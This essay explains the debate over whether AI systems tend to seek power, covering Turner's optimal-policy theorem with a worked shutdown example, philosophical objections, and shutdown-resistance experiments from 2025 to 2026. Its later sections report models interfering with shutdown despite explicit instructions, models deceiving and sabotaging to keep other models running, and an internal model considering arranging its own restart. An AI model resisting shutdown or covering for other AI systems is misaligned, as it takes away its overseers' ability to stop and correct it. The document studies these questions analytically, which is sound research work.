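The debate came last and did unusually badly. When a reader asked why it had received only negative votes, Turner quoted his review. Last place doesn't necessarily mean that voters thought the debate worthless, since every post on the ballot had two nominations and a review, and one voter thought even the posts at the bottom were excellent. Voters also didn't object to a post just because it reported someone else's opinions, since one on the AI researcher Chris Olah's views about safety tied at 20.5.

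The ranking doesn't show whether the review persuaded anyone, because the results don't include how many voters read it or what they thought beforehand. Some had probably reached Turner's conclusion on their own. One commenter, apparently Pace, couldn't imagine the transcript going in the book, though he offered to ask the debaters for permission if people voted it in. After the results came out, Pace joked that he would tell his friends he had made a post with unanimously negative votes. Another user added that they had nominated it, and a third pointed out that neither Pace nor the nominator had voted for it.

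## The question Turner said they should have debated

Turner's question can mean how likely it is that seeking power is optimal for an ideal agent, or how likely it is that training produces a real system that seeks power. The first question has an exact answer, given a model of the world and a probability for each possible objective. The second depends on what trained systems actually do, and much of the direct evidence on that dates from 2025 and 2026.

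*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) took up the question about optimality, and was published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Its introduction cites the Facebook thread (under the author name "Various") among works suggesting that people worry about power-seeking only because they imagine machines as human. Turner and colleagues answer that the tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the environment, whatever the machine is like.

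### What the theorem proves

They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of objectives:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V\** is the total reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from there. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over objectives, weighted by how likely each one is. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

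The main results rest on a symmetry. Suppose going right gives an agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, with different states in the same roles, and perhaps some extra options too. For any objective that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces an objective that makes going right better. At least as many objectives therefore favour going right as favour going left.

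In the paper, "most reward functions" means that if you take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each rearrangement counts once, however unlikely anyone is to build a machine with that objective.

Models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead end up in several other lasting states, most objectives favour avoiding shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

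The result isn't true by definition, because the action that gives more power is sometimes a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a route that keeps three final outcomes open and one that keeps only two. With rewards drawn at random, the three-outcome route gives more power but is optimal only a third of the time.

### A worked example

This example doesn't come from the paper. An agent can shut down permanently, or stay on and then choose one of three other permanent outcomes, A, B and C. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final outcome matters. The rewards for shutdown, A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

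If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the state where the agent chooses between A, B and C is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The vote also gives 3/4, because four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to A, B or C.

Now suppose that designers make 90 per cent of objectives favour shutdown, and the rest are random as before. The probability that staying on is optimal falls to

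0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

The theorem still holds if the designers' objectives reward shutdown and nothing else. Rearranging the rewards gives three other versions of their plan, in which 90 per cent of objectives favour A, B and C respectively. In each of those, staying on is optimal with probability 0.975. Three of the four versions therefore favour staying on, but the designers chose the one that favours shutdown.

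The theorem therefore doesn't settle LeCun's point about chosen objectives. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply only that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. A machine whose only objective is to be off is useless, so designers need objectives that get a job done and still favour shutdown when people ask for it. The theorem doesn't show how often designers would succeed.

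### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner himself later became a harsh critic of the theorem. In May 2023 he added a warning to his post explaining the results, saying the mathematics was correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because real systems don't follow optimal policies. Another researcher had told him this years earlier, arguing that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computing power. This researcher knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that he had been very wrong and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful.

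His other reason was that reward is not a trained system's goal. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the system so that the behavior that earned the reward becomes more likely. The system may end up pursuing something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent whose trainers rewarded it for opening chests with keys. It learned to collect keys, and where there were plenty of keys it ignored the chests. Someone who had worked out the optimal policy for its reward function would not have predicted this.

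Turner's original defence still answers part of the criticism. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could be sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. If people can see that shutdown would stop an AI system from reaching its goal, a capable system can probably see it too, even if its plans are far from optimal. This argument applies only if the system has goals and makes plans to reach them. Training might instead produce a system that mostly follows rules. Turner now thinks the theorems may be informative about goals a system represents internally, a narrower claim than his original one.

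He had dropped the assumption of optimality before issuing the warning. In a 2022 paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli studied "retargetable" decision-makers, which someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the goal. If enough of the possible outcomes require power, most settings lead to power-seeking. This result covers agents that settle for a good enough plan and agents that choose the best of a few random plans.

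The worked example shows why optimality matters so little here. An agent that considers only two of the four outcomes, picked at random, and chooses the better one still stays on with probability 3/4. Shutdown is among the two half the time, and is then the better one half the time. Poor planning can even undo the designers' work. If 90 per cent of objectives favour shutdown, this agent stays on with probability 0.525, because half the time it doesn't consider shutting down.

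The 2022 paper answers the complaint about optimality well, but it still counts settings without showing which ones developers will choose or what training will produce. Turner thought it made a milder version of his earlier mistake about reward. His views on the danger also changed. In 2021 he told AXRP, Filan's podcast, that a maximising AI system would choose a non-catastrophic outcome under only a very small set of objective functions, though he already doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about alignment. By September 2024 he was no longer especially pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse.

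### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doesn't dispute the proofs but argues that they fall far short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful but have other goals that outweigh it, which extends LeCun's argument about brakes to everything a system values.

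Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown is far less than taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Tarsney (2025) offers a partial reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which option gives it more power. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. So the theory may predict little about a coffee robot and more about the systems that worried Russell.

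Thorstad also objects to the way the argument counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the worked example, replacing shutdown with nine harmless lasting outcomes would bring the total to twelve, and the probability that A, B or C is best would fall from 3/4 to 1/4.

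The natural reply is that an agent with a real goal would value all nine states like shutdown. A robot that wants to deliver coffee, for example, delivers none in any of them, so its rewards would not be nine independent draws. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If nine harmless states can amount to one, we can't predict an agent's choice from the number of states on each side. That means giving up the figure of 3/4 too, but not Russell's argument, which is about whether a robot needs to be on to achieve a particular goal.

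Thorstad's third objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds more rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but this doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Turner had replied to this sort of objection in 2021 by arguing that a computer program that swaps the rewards of two states is only slightly longer than the program for the original objective, so bad objectives needn't be much more complicated than good ones. But his formal guarantee is weak. If the swap takes ten extra bits and every bit halves an objective's probability, it guarantees only that power-seeking objectives are at least 1/1,024 as likely as the others. Turner thought they were much more likely than that but hadn't proved it.

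A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar comes closer to Turner's question about training. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it behave optimally in the situations it met during training. They describe a new situation in which most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats learning as if it had no effect beyond the training examples. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before.

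This is a strong objection to the assumption, because generalising to new cases is much of what makes modern AI useful. The best reply is that developers may give their systems little experience of shutdown requests, and it is unclear what the systems would then generalise from. Thorstad accepts that more training on shutdown requests might help, but notes that the theorem doesn't address this.

He adds that a request to shut down is information. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system that cares about what people want should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. This argument is close to Russell's own proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and Russell co-wrote one of the papers Thorstad cites for it. It helps only if developers build systems that care about what people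 want, as Russell was urging them to do.

### Whether trained models resist shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and they counted it as resisting if it managed to carry on with later problems.

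According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. With an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. In the worst case Schlatter and colleagues found, a model interfered with shutdown in 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

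*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model went straight ahead with the shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. That rose to 84 per cent when the team warned it in advance and told it to comply, and to 100 per cent when they made clear that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply. The rate stayed at 100 per cent even when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

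The 7 per cent figure isn't comparable with Palisade's results, because the DeepMind team counted any other action as non-compliance, including looking around. Even with a perfect score in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. The team didn't claim that its instructions would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well in the team's own test.

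### Survival or an unfinished task

The DeepMind team attributed the models' behavior to confusion over conflicting instructions and concluded that the test was little evidence of a survival drive. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One reader thought this missed the point, because the models' reasoning had identified avoiding shutdown as useful for their task, and an explicit instruction had merely outweighed that when one was given. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might be useful for a task.

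A DeepMind researcher replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The reader answered that the narrow kind was what had worried people all along, since a more capable system would notice that staying on helps with many more tasks. A Palisade researcher also said they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the models mostly seemed to be trying to finish their work.

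So the two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Russell's coffee robot has no survival drive either, and avoids shutdown only so that it can fetch the coffee. The tests support his account of why a machine might resist shutdown, but only partly support LeCun's view that safeguards will work. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, and DeepMind's wording ended it in the three models its team tested. But Grok 4 usually kept resisting after Palisade's researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

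Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's results. Two are good ones: nothing harmful was at stake, and the results come from a single study of a single task. His third reason, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, holds only for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. His fourth is that clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests. This is reassuring about models that put explicit instructions first, but it doesn't show that future models will do so.

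Other experiments are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had found models deceiving people and sabotaging systems to stop *other* models from being switched off, which the researchers called "peer preservation". A follow-up Fortune article (2026) gave some of their possible explanations, including patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents. Critics told reporters that the study treated the models too much like people. One of them, Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, said that "models are just doing weird things", according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

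Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which cites the German newspaper *Bild*. Some gave ethical reasons, and one compared switching the other system off to killing it.

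If the models are imitating people, the debaters overlooked a possible source of a survival drive. LeCun and Zador argued that machines never went through natural selection, but language models learn from text written by people, who did. Models trained on that text could pick up a reluctance to let anyone die without working out that survival is useful. Turner's theorems are about which actions serve an objective, so they don't cover habits a system copies.

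A case at OpenAI shows how unclear real behaviour can be. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes an internal model, working as a researcher's assistant, that learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved to the new system by itself. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't count this as misalignment, but said other incidents could be more serious if a model thinks about and prepares for shutdown.
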